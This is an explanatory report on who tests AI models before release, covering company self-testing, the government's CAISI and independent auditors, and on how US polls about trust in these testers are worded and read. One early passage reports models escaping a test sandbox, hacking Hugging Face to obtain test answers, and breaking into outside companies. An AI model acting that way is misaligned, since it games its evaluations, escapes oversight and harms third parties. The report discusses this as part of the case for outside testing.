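# Whom the public trusts to test AI models: government agencies, independent auditors or the companies themselves

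## Who tests AI models, and how polls ask about it

AI companies usually test new models for dangers before releasing them. In the United States, a government agency and a few outside organisations also test some models. Pollsters have begun to ask the public which of these testers it trusts, and independent experts usually rank first. To interpret these results, a reader needs to know what each tester does and how the pollster worded the question.

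A safety test is meant to show whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves in ways its developer did not intend. Testers set the model tasks and score the results, or review records of what it did during training and everyday use. For example, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, build several tests for Claude Mythos Preview. In one of them, described in the online summary *SecureBio*, the model has to design DNA fragments that would assemble into a disease-causing virus and evade the screening that gene synthesis companies apply to their orders. A model that can do both could help an attacker, so its developer has to choose safeguards or hold the model back.

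Other tests are harder to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, who works for a testing organisation but was giving a personal view, argued that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks (standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended), but Cotra (2026) pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a model may have learned in training to do well on them. Interpreting the results therefore depends a good deal on the tester's judgement, which is one reason the choice of tester matters.

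### The companies

Self-testing means that a company tests the safety of its own model. It is usually part of self-regulation, in which the company also writes and enforces its own safety rules. Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) describes an example of both. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised to test its most advanced models for misuse and accidents and to deploy only those that passed. Anthropic conceded in the same post that this was insufficient because a single private company was making all the decisions.

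Companies do most of the testing partly because they have most of the resources. Private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, according to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), an opinion piece arguing for better-funded independent research.

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies disclosed failures in their own testing. OpenAI reported in July that some of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, during a test. The models reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, to get the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed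 at the time. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This fits the Anthropic case but slightly overstates the OpenAI one, because Hugging Face's security team had also spotted suspicious activity. Both writers are advocates on this issue, and Andrew Freedman heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification.

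### The government tester

The main government tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. CAISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with their developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says it focuses on national security, specifically cyberattacks, biological risks and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway doubts that CAISI is an independent judge, because developers can decline to take part and CAISI presents itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Its remit also excludes privacy, false information and other issues that the public might consider part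 of safety.

President Trump added a second channel on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Federal agencies first build a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, then uses it to decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer with such a model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise a compulsory licence or permit. It provides for sharing assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but not for publishing them. The order does not mention CAISI, though Davis Wright Tremaine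 thought the new process might build on the centre's existing evaluations.

The government also has powers beyond the voluntary framework. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to require government approval before any foreign national could use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, citing a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was and said it could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. They were still offline two weeks later, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).

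### Third-party auditors

Third-party auditors are private or nonprofit organisations outside both the developer and the government that test or review models. Developers usually call them evaluators or assessors. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), one of the most prominent, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems. METR's *Updates* include pre-release evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and several reviews of Anthropic's risk reports on its own models.

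In autumn 2026 two developers gave outside evaluators more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants.

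The four groups have separate and fairly narrow assignments at OpenAI. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, has a team of six there for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one particular kind. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review the company's own alignment tests, so an outsider is checking self-testing. Goodfire analyses the inner workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

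Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but several safety researchers said that the November programme fell well short of it. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such arrangements and that it expects to deepen them. By early December, Apollo Research had also complained that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, perhaps too much for Apollo to reach a firm finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

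Testers are funded in different ways. METR is funded mainly by donations and accepts no money from AI companies or gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies, and it gets a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. Other testers work directly for the developer. In 2024 Anthropic said that it had subcontracted firms such as Gryphon Scientific to build tests, and it foresaw private companies one day carrying out legally required tests, much as accounting firms audit a company's books. Its October announcement sets a stricter standard for independence, under which an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and not depend on it for money or operations.

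The developers also keep some control over what third-party auditors publish. Anthropic can require redactions, though it cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose that this had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in the review. It accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

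OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research, which Mowshowitz quotes, have similar rules on redaction. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter about conversations with employees, since Apollo may publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under either company's terms, readers may not see all the evidence, but the auditor can say that something is missing.

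### Four proposals and three jobs

Developers take part in nearly all of this testing by choice, and several proposals would change that or formalise the arrangements. One would create a government office with the power to block a release. This goes further than the compulsory pre-release reviews that, according to FGS Global, national security hawks wanted in the June order and did not get. Google prefers an industry-backed organisation under federal oversight that would set safety standards and verify voluntary audits (Walker, 2026, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body at the June G7 summit. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) replied that a standard without enforcement is only a suggestion. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create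 a market of licensed independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that would check whether a company's safety rules keep catastrophic risks within acceptable bounds. States have started to legislate too. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028.

These proposals divide three jobs differently: writing the rules, including how much danger is too much; running the tests; and deciding whether a model goes on sale. Under self-regulation, one company does all three. METR only tests and reviews, and has no say over release. The June order lets the NSA's director decide which models count as powerful but leaves their release to the developer, whereas the Commerce Department's directive ten days later was in effect a decision about release. Google's standards body would write the rules and check the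 audits, but a company that disliked the result could presumably still release its model.

A person can reasonably want different people to do each job, such as engineers to run the tests and elected officials to decide on release. If a pollster asks only who should "make sure AI is safe", respondents have to guess which job the question is about, and two people who give the same answer may have guessed differently.

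### How pollsters ask

Most polls on the subject use one of three types of question. In a rating question, respondents say how much they trust each institution. In a select-all question, they can choose as many institutions as they like, so the shares can add up to more than 100 percent. In a forced-choice question, they must pick one option, and the options sometimes include "not sure."

The form can change the headline even when nobody's opinion changes. Take an invented sample of 100 people. Of these, 45 have a great deal of trust in independent experts, some trust in the government and none in the companies. Another 30 have a great deal of trust in the companies, some in experts and none in the government. The last 25 trust only the government, and trust it a great deal. Suppose that everyone answers every question sincerely:

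| Question | Experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating: at least some trust | 75 | 70 | 30 |
| Rating: a great deal of trust | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Select-all: name everyone you trust | 75 | 70 | 30 |
| Forced choice among all three | 45 | 25 | 30 |
| Forced choice, government or companies | not offered | 70 | 30 |

A newspaper could accurately report from the first row that the public trusts government testers almost as much as experts, or from the fourth that companies rank above the government. The results differ because the government is the second choice of the 45 people in the largest group, and the question behind the fourth row records only first choices. The two rating rows differ in the same way, although they come from a single question, because the pollster chose where to draw the line between trust and distrust.

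Chance also affects poll results, because pollsters ask some people and not everyone. The margin of error is how far this alone is likely to move a result from the true figure. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near one half, that is about 3 percentage points either way with 1,000 respondents and nearly 6 with 300, which might be the number from one party. The margin on a gap between two answers to the same question is wider than the margin on either answer alone. If the 30 to 25 lead of companies over government in the table came from 1,000 people, the margin on that 5-point gap would be about 4.6 points, slightly less than the lead itself. With 500 people, the margin would be about 6.5 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance.

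In a split-ballot experiment, pollsters divide a sample at random and show each half a different wording of a question. Because the halves are otherwise alike, any gap in the answers larger than chance would produce is due to the wording.

All this arithmetic depends on a random sample, which many polls do not have. They draw on an opt-in panel, a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Pollsters weight the answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education, but this does not reliably correct for other traits. People who join online panels may well be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which could bias a poll about AI. The margin of error reported with an opt-in result covers only chance variation in sampling and does not include this kind of bias.

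## Check which job the question assigns: running tests, writing rules or approving release

In spring 2025 Gallup asked the same group of Americans who should test AI systems and who should write the rules for the companies that build them. Support for individual companies was far higher for testing than for rule-writing, so a poll about one job is a poor guide to opinion on the other.

Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit, and questioned 3,128 US adults online in April and May 2025 (Uchida, *Key takeaways on Americans' use and knowledge of and trust in AI*, 2025). Gallup calls the sample nationally representative. The respondents appear to come from the Gallup Panel, whose members Gallup recruits at random, so the usual worry about opt-in panels does not apply. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ±1.8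 percentage points for a share near 50%, and weighting makes the margin somewhat wider.

The testing question was about who should conduct safety tests and evaluations of AI systems before their release. The rule-writing question was about who should create rules and regulations for private companies developing AI. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report these shares, in percent:

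| Job | Independent experts | Government | Companies together | Each company alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | 72 | 48 | no figure | 37 |
| Writing rules | no figure | 54 | 53 | 16 |

Each row adds up to more than 100 percent, so respondents must have been able to give more than one answer. They may have ticked names on a list or said yes or no to each name. People tend to endorse more items in the yes-or-no format, so if the survey used it, all the shares could be somewhat higher. The calculations below hold for both formats.

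### Companies as testers and as rule-writers

Only 16 percent wanted each company to write its own rules, but 37 percent wanted each company to test its own systems. The same people answered both questions, so a difference between samples cannot explain the gap. That 37 percent gave companies a part in testing is evidence against reading the 72 percent support for experts as a flat rejection of self-testing.

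One possible reason is that a company writing its own rules decides how much danger is too much, while a company that only runs the tests may be measuring its model against a limit someone else set. The second company could still cheat or make mistakes, but it could not change the limit. This is a guess, because Gallup's published results do not include people's reasons.

Some of the rise from 16 to 37 percent may come from the answer options and not from the job. Respondents to the rule-writing question could choose companies working together on a shared set of rules, and 53 percent did. Someone who broadly trusts the industry might have preferred that to letting each company set its own rules. If the testing question had no such option, the same person could express that trust only by choosing to leave testing to each company.

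The share of respondents who gave companies some part in writing rules, alone or jointly, is between 53 and 69 percent, depending on how many chose both options. Even the lower figure is well above the 37 percent for company testing. The survey supports the narrow claim that companies acting alone are more acceptable as testers than as rule-writers, but it would be wrong to conclude that Americans trust the industry more with tests than with rules.

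The wording may also matter. As Vigers and Lall describe the options, each company would be "allowed" to create its own rules but "should" conduct tests, which sounds more like a duty. The question was about who should test, which is not quite the same as whom people trust to test. A person who distrusts a carmaker can still think it ought to crash-test its cars. Similarly, some of the 37 percent may want AI companies to do the work and pay for it without being inclined to believe the results.

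A pollster could separate these explanations with a split-ballot experiment that gives both halves of the sample the same list of institutions and the same verb, and changes only the job. Without such an experiment, the 21-point gap is good evidence that people treat the two jobs differently, but it doesn't reliably measure the size of the difference.

The government's share changes much less, from 54 percent for writing rules to 48 percent for testing, but its rank changes more. It is level with companies working together on writing rules, where a one-point lead is too small to mean anything, and 24 points behind independent experts on testing. Vigers and Lall give no figure for experts as rule-writers, and experts might have come first there too. The public may want government to write the rules and experts to run the tests, but these figures are not enough to show that.

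"Rules" is also a broad word. Nearly everyone (97 percent) agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules and regulations. In another question, 80 percent wanted the government to maintain rules for safety and data security even if that meant AI developed more slowly. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. Some may have been thinking of limits on dangerous capabilities, and others of how their personal data is handled.

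Neither question was about approving a release, which people may want to keep separate from testing. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* provides some evidence of this from a June 2026 poll. In that poll, 80 percent favoured letting the federal government block a risky system. Asked who should have the final say in a dispute over safety, 49 percent chose the government and 16 percent chose the companies. The companies' share is far below Gallup's 37 percent for testing, but the answer formats also differ, so the difference between the jobs may not explain the whole gap.

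### How many people named more than one tester

The three testing shares add up to 157 percent, so Gallup's respondents gave an average of 1.57 answers each, compared with 1.23 for rule-writing. They were more willing to divide up the testing, which makes sense because several organisations can test the same model, but two sets of rules may conflict.

The published shares do not reveal exactly how many people named both experts and the government, but they do set limits. Take 100 respondents, of whom 72 named experts and 28 did not. The government had 48 supporters. Even if all 28 people who left out experts named the government, the other 20 supporters must have come from among the 72:

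72 + 48 − 100 = 20

So at least 20 percent of respondents wanted both experts and the government to test, and at most 28 percent can have wanted the government without experts. If some people answered "not sure" and named nobody, the overlap is larger still. It could be as high as 48 percent, in which case everyone who named the government also named experts. (Gallup rounds its shares, so each of these limits could be off by about a point.)

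The same calculation for experts and companies gives a minimum overlap of 9 percent (72 + 37 − 100), so at most 28 percent can have wanted companies to test without experts. The 37 percent therefore includes people who want a company's own tests alongside an outsider's, and fewer than 37 percent would leave the job entirely to companies.

A similar calculation shows that at least 28.5 percent of respondents named two or more testers of any kind, and the true figure could be as high as 78.5 percent. If everyone had given exactly one answer, the shares would add up to 100. The extra 57 points come from second and third answers, and each person could give at most two of those.

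### Why the result does not show a single favourite

Because so many people named several testers, the survey cannot show which one they would choose if only one could do the job. A respondent who named both experts and the government may strongly prefer one of them, but the survey counts both answers equally.

The following invented sample of 100 people matches Gallup's three shares exactly. The last two columns show two ways the same people might choose if they had to pick one tester.

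| Testers named | People | Sole choice, case A | Sole choice, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts and government | 30 | experts | government |
| Experts and companies | 20 | experts | companies |
| Government and companies | 7 | government | government |
| Experts only | 22 | experts | experts |
| Government only | 11 | government | government |
| Companies only | 10 | companies | companies |

In case A, 72 people choose experts, 18 choose the government and 10 choose companies. In case B, 48 choose the government, 30 choose companies and 22 choose experts. Gallup would have reported the same headline in both cases. Case B is far-fetched, because everyone who named experts along with another group would have to prefer the other group. But the three shares don't rule it out, and even a milder version would greatly shrink the experts' lead.

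Second place is uncertain for the same reason. The government's lead over companies, 48 to 37, is too large to be due to chance, but the government might not win a direct choice between the two. People who named both add equally to both totals, so the 11-point lead comes entirely from people who named only one. We don't know which of the two the other respondents, who named both or neither, would prefer.

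At least 15 percent of respondents named neither the government nor companies (100 − 48 − 37), and the share is higher if some named both. Most of this group presumably named experts alone. If all 15 percent preferred companies to the government, companies would lead by 52 to 48. That is unlikely, but a poll that forces people to choose between the two could put companies ahead without contradicting Gallup.

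Much of this is lost when other people quote the survey. A memo by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) lists the 72 percent for independent experts but leaves out the 48 percent for the government and the 37 percent for companies. On its own, the 72 percent looks like a preference for experts over the government, although at least 20 of those 72 points came from people who wanted both. The memo also refers to tests of AI "products and services" but omits the words about testing before release. Readers therefore can't tell whether the job is checking products already on sale or deciding whether they are safe to launch, which are different tasks.

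### The 2026 survey

Gallup and SCSP surveyed another 3,152 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) summarises the findings on AI use, trust in the technology, training and the economy, but gives no result on who should test AI or write the rules, so it doesn't show whether opinion has changed since spring 2025. Anyone quoting the spring 2025 figures should therefore include their date. Public Citizen dates them to September 2025, the month they were published. Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) covered the first results on 17 September, more than four months after the interviews began.

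Events since then could have changed people's minds. The respondents answered a year before President Trump's order on testing and the Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's models. Even a repeat of the question in June 2026 would have been too early to show any effect of the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. Those failures might have reduced trust in companies as testers, while the dispute over the restrictions could have raised or lowered trust in the government.

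The 2026 summary includes some trends, but they don't measure trust in the people who test AI. The share of adults who call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 percent in a year, while trust in the technology stayed low and largely unchanged. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous may strongly trust the experts who look for the dangers, or may want such experts because they distrust AI.

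### Jobs that other polls assign

Several other polls appear to cover the same ground as Gallup's testing question but assign a different job:

- "Govern AI" is the job in a survey by Fathom (2025), the organisation that promotes independent verification. It found that 56 percent trusted independent subject matter experts to do this and 35 percent trusted the federal government. Governing could mean writing the rules, running the tests, blocking a release or all of these, so the result cannot be pinned to testing.
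- "Use AI responsibly" is the phrase in a survey by Gallup (2026) and Bentley University about trust in businesses. Most businesses that use AI did not build it. A bank that screens loan applications with a model could use it responsibly or irresponsibly without ever having tested it for dangerous capabilities.
- "Manage and operate" comes from Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, who treat the answers as views on oversight, although an operator runs the system and is one of the parties that a tester is supposed to check.
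- "Determine development", the wording of the Future of Life Institute (2025), is about who decides what to build, and that decision comes before there is a finished model to test.
- "Monitor AI safety" is the closest to testing. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that rates large companies, found that 23 percent of daily AI users wanted a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to do it. Another 18 percent chose a coalition of AI companies, and 20 percent were not sure. But the FDA mostly reviews trials that drug companies run or pay for, and then decides whether the drug may go on sale. People who want an FDA for AI may be choosing who approves the release, and be content for the company to run the tests.

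## Read the trust ratings given to each institution separately

Respondents rate each institution separately, so they can trust all of them or none. Independent experts rank first in every recent rating below that includes them. Companies rank above the government in some polls and below it in others. These polls cover broader jobs, such as managing AI or using it responsibly, and none has a question about testing a model before release, so they are only indirect evidence of whom people would trust as a tester.

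### The 2018 survey

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2020) reports one of the first detailed surveys, conducted in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. The polling company YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults from its online panel, chosen to match a random sample of the population on key demographic traits. Zhang and Dafoe both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, and philanthropic funders paid for the study.

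Respondents rated how much confidence they had in institutions to develop AI in the best interests of the public and to manage its development and use. For each of these two tasks, every respondent rated five institutions picked at random from a list of 15, so roughly 600 to 830 people rated each institution, with a margin of error of 3 to 4 points.

Respondents had the most confidence in university researchers and the US military to develop AI, with 50 and 49 percent expressing at least a fair amount. Respondents weren't asked about either group for managing AI, so the 50 percent figure doesn't measure trust in universities to oversee it.

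Tech companies came first on managing AI. The table below uses the full results that GovAI (2019) published, in percent. The last column leaves out people who skipped the question or answered "I don't know."

| Institution | Great deal or fair amount of confidence | Don't know | Confidence among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech companies | 42 | 13 | 48 |
| Partnership on AI | 39 | 19 | 48 |
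| Non-government scientific organisations | 38 | 21 | 48 |
| US federal government | 27 | 13 | 31 |
| Facebook | 21 | 13 | 24 |

(The text of both publications gives 41 percent for tech companies and 26 percent for the federal government, but the answers in the tables add up to 42 and 27.)

The Partnership on AI is an association of companies, academics and civil society groups. It and the scientific organisations were the closest things on the list to independent experts. In 2018 their ratings were still level with the companies'. The small gap between them in the first column is within the range of chance, and it disappears among people with an opinion. The companies already led the federal government by 15 points, which is much too large a gap to be chance.

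The companies' rating also depended on whether the question named a specific company. Microsoft got 38 percent, Amazon 35, Google and Apple 33 each, and Facebook, which had recently been through the Cambridge Analytica data scandal, 21. These five average 32 percent, 10 points below the rating for "tech companies" in general. People asked about a whole industry may think of the firms they like, so a poll that rates "AI companies" could easily overstate trust in the company whose model needs testing.

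Some of the categories have also changed since then. The question about developing AI used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit research organisation, and 40 percent of respondents expressed confidence in that category. OpenAI began turning itself into a company the following year.

### Fathom's ratings and the jump in 2026

Fathom's ratings come closest to a recent series. Philanthropists fund the organisation and, according to Fathom's *AI Governance*, it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. But it campaigns for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which it polls on separately, and its case is stronger if the public trusts experts more than government and industry.

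The ratings from three of its surveys are below, in percent:

| Institution | July 2024 | August–September 2025 | January–February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | no figure | 56 | 71 |
| Technology companies | 50 | 50 | 61 |
| Federal agencies | 45 (as "federal government") | 42 | 51 |
| Elected officials in Washington | 39 | 35 | 37 |

The July 2024 survey was an online poll of 1,515 registered voters. Fathom (2024) reported that the highest rating, 65 percent, went to a "public-private coalition" of companies, scholars and policy experts. Such a coalition differs from a group of independent experts because the companies would be members.

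In the 2025 survey reported in Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 2,036 people were asked how much they trusted each institution to ensure "proper guardrails" in AI development. They could answer "a lot", "some", "not too much", "not at all" or "don't know", and Fathom counted the first two as trust. The stated margin of error was about 2 points.

In the body of the 2025 document, 42 percent trusted federal agencies and 35 percent trusted elected officials in Washington. The summary reports the 35 percent as trust in "the federal government", and this is the figure readers are most likely to see. A government tester such as CAISI is an agency, so 42 percent is the more relevant figure. It puts agencies 8 points behind the companies, compared with 15 points using the summary's figure.

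The results also depend on whether "some" trust is counted. If only "a lot" counts, 22 percent trust experts, 20 percent trust technology companies and 14 percent trust federal agencies. The experts' lead over companies shrinks from 6 points to 2, which could be chance, and companies move ahead of "independent organizations" (18 percent) and nonprofits (16 percent). However, 20 percent had no trust at all in the companies, compared with 11 percent for experts.

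Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that by early 2026, trust in experts had risen by 15 points, in companies by 11, in federal agencies by 9 and in elected officials by only 2. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 summaries gives a 16-point rise for the government, but that figure compares trust in elected officials with trust in agencies.

Even the correct increases are surprisingly large. The ratings had barely moved in the 14 months before the 2025 survey, and then three of them jumped in five months. (Fathom published the 2026 results in the spring, but the interviews ran from 29 January to 4 February.) Other pollsters were finding less trust, though they asked about different things:

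- Morning Consult, a polling company, found that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 percent in August 2025 to 36 percent in May 2026. Its average score for ten AI brands, trust minus distrust, fell from about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, as Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, describes.
- Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent between 2025 and 2026 in the Bentley University survey that the previous section mentioned. Among adults under 30 it fell from 30 to 20 percent, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026).

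These results don't directly contradict Fathom's. Morning Consult's brand scores were near their peak between Fathom's two surveys, and some of the later decline came after Fathom finished interviewing. People can also turn against a technology without changing their minds about who should oversee it. Zhang and Dafoe found that trust in the institutions did not predict support for developing AI. Still, it would be odd for trust in AI companies to rise by 11 points when several related measures were levelling off or about to fall.

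A change in the sample is one possible explanation. In 2025, 48 percent of Fathom's respondents used AI at least weekly. Five months later it was nearly two-thirds, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Morning Consult recorded a similar rise in chatbot use, from 31 to 49 percent, but over almost two years. Fathom may therefore have reached a group of people who were keener on AI than those it reached in 2025. The share who were mainly concerned about AI also fell, from 33 to 23 percent. (Axios gives the 2026 sample as 2,036 people, exactly the same number as in 2025. This could be a coincidence or a slip.)

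Having more AI users in the sample would probably raise average trust. Anthropic (2026) found that people who use AI every day both at work and at home are more trusting of every institution it asked about, including AI companies. But this can explain only part of the jump. Even if weekly users were 30 points more trusting than everyone else, a very large difference, a 17-point rise in their share would raise average trust by only about 5 points (0.17 × 30).

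A change in the answer options could account for more. Fathom's summaries of the 2026 survey give the percentages but not the exact question or the list of answers. In 2025, 12 percent answered "don't know" about experts, and 8 percent did so about companies and federal agencies. If the 2026 survey did not offer this answer, and these people would have divided in the same way as everyone else, the comparable 2025 ratings would be 64 percent for experts, 54 for companies and 46 for agencies. That would account for about half of the rise for experts and about two-fifths of the rise for companies and agencies.

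Together, the two changes could produce most of the increase, but they should have raised trust in elected officials as well. Removing "don't know" alone would have raised officials' rating from 35 to 39 percent, but in 2026 it was 37. Either real trust in officials fell while the method pushed their rating up, or some of the increase for the other institutions was real, and we can't tell which from the published figures. Each survey is reasonable evidence of how its respondents ranked the institutions, and the ranking was the same both times, but it would be unwise to cite the difference between the surveys as a trend.

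### Other jobs and other sponsors

Laughlin's report for Morning Consult has a rating that is harsher on everyone. The company asked 1,048 adults on 6 May 2026 whether various people and institutions could be trusted to use AI responsibly. It reported net trust, which is the share who said yes minus the share who said no:

| Person or institution | Net trust |
|---|---|
| Yourself | +16 |
| Schools and universities | −3 |
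| AI companies | −14 |
| Large tech companies | −18 |
| State and local government | −22 |
| Federal government | −28 |

The poll did not include independent experts as an option, so it cannot show whether they would have ranked first. The closest option was schools and universities, but the question was about using AI, which may make people think of homework before research.

A net score also doesn't show how many people had no opinion. The −14 for AI companies could mean that 43 percent trusted them and 57 percent did not, or that 30 percent did, 44 percent did not and the rest were unsure. The federal government scored 14 points lower than AI companies, but it was rated as a user of AI, which could bring to mind surveillance or automated decisions about benefits. Someone who fears those uses might not object to a federal laboratory testing a company's model.

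The Anthropic Public Record found the opposite order, with government trusted more than AI companies. YouGov surveyed 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December 2025, and Anthropic paid for the survey. Forty-three percent trusted independent experts to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent for the federal government, 20 percent for international bodies, 19 percent for state and local government and 15 percent for AI companies.

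Anthropic is an AI company, so it had little reason to want that last number. It had more reason to want the experts to lead, because it proposes compulsory independent testing of the most advanced models. The sample is large enough to rule out chance as the cause of the 5-point gap between the federal government and the companies, though an opt-in panel can be biased at any size. The five shares add up to 117 percent, so respondents must have been able to trust more than one institution. Anthropic's summary does not say whether they ticked names on a list or rated each one on a scale.

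This uncertainty makes the levels hard to compare. Only two months before Anthropic's survey began, Fathom found that 50 percent trusted technology companies, compared with 15 percent in Anthropic's survey. People who would give a company "some" trust on a scale might well not tick it on a list. But that does not explain why the two surveys ranked the institutions differently, because companies ranked above federal agencies in Fathom's survey even when only "a lot" of trust counts.

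People express even less trust when asked about those who run the companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 74 percent of American adults polled had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent of all respondents who had none. Another 21 percent had some trust, and 3 percent had a lot.

Morning Consult's figures on AI leaders look milder than Quinnipiac's. Its respondents judged a series of statements about American AI companies. 12 percent agreed that the leaders are generally credible and trustworthy and 28 percent agreed that untrustworthy people run the companies, so at least 60 percent agreed with neither. Quinnipiac offered degrees of trust, and nearly everyone picked one. Many people seem to have weakly held opinions of AI executives that they express only when asked directly. Morning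 Consult's brand ratings fit this explanation, since 73 percent had no opinion of Anthropic and 44 percent had none of OpenAI.

Quinnipiac got its 74 percent figure after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their testing failures that summer, and after public warnings about AI agents acting on their own. The disclosures and warnings may have reduced trust, but we can't tell by how much without an earlier poll that asked the same question. The poll also doesn't measure trust in the engineers who run the tests, whom people may trust more than the chief executive.

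In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. This is strong evidence that people want an outside limit on the companies, but it does not show which outsiders they trust. The question did not specify who would write the standards or check that companies met them. Government testers and private auditors are both independent of the developer, so a supporter of either could say yes.

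### How much is just general reputation

People may answer a question about AI by giving their usual opinion of Congress or big tech. Gallup's yearly questions on confidence in institutions, which do not mention AI, help to check this. In the 2026 survey, Gallup telephoned a random sample of 1,001 adults between 1 and 15 June, with a margin of error of 4 points. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) gives these results, in percent:

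| Institution | Great deal or quite a lot | The same plus "some" | Very little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher education | 38 | 75 | 24 |
| The presidency | 27 | 44 | 51 |
| Large technology companies | 20 | 58 | 39 |
| Congress | 9 | 43 | 52 |

The presidency is 7 points ahead of the technology companies in the first column, which is Gallup's usual headline figure, but 14 points behind them in the second. Opinion of the presidency is sharply divided, with few people in the middle, whereas 38 percent have "some" confidence in the companies. Companies will therefore tend to rank above the president if a pollster counts mild trust, but may rank below if only strong trust is counted. Higher education leads this group in both columns, just as experts lead in the polls on AI.

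The gap between the presidency and Congress is also a reason to be careful with the word "government". In the first column, confidence in the presidency is three times as high as confidence in Congress, and neither institution tests AI models. Gallup's list does not include federal agencies. The closest institution on it is the military, at 61 percent, and a respondent who knew that the NSA's director has a part in the June order might think of the military.

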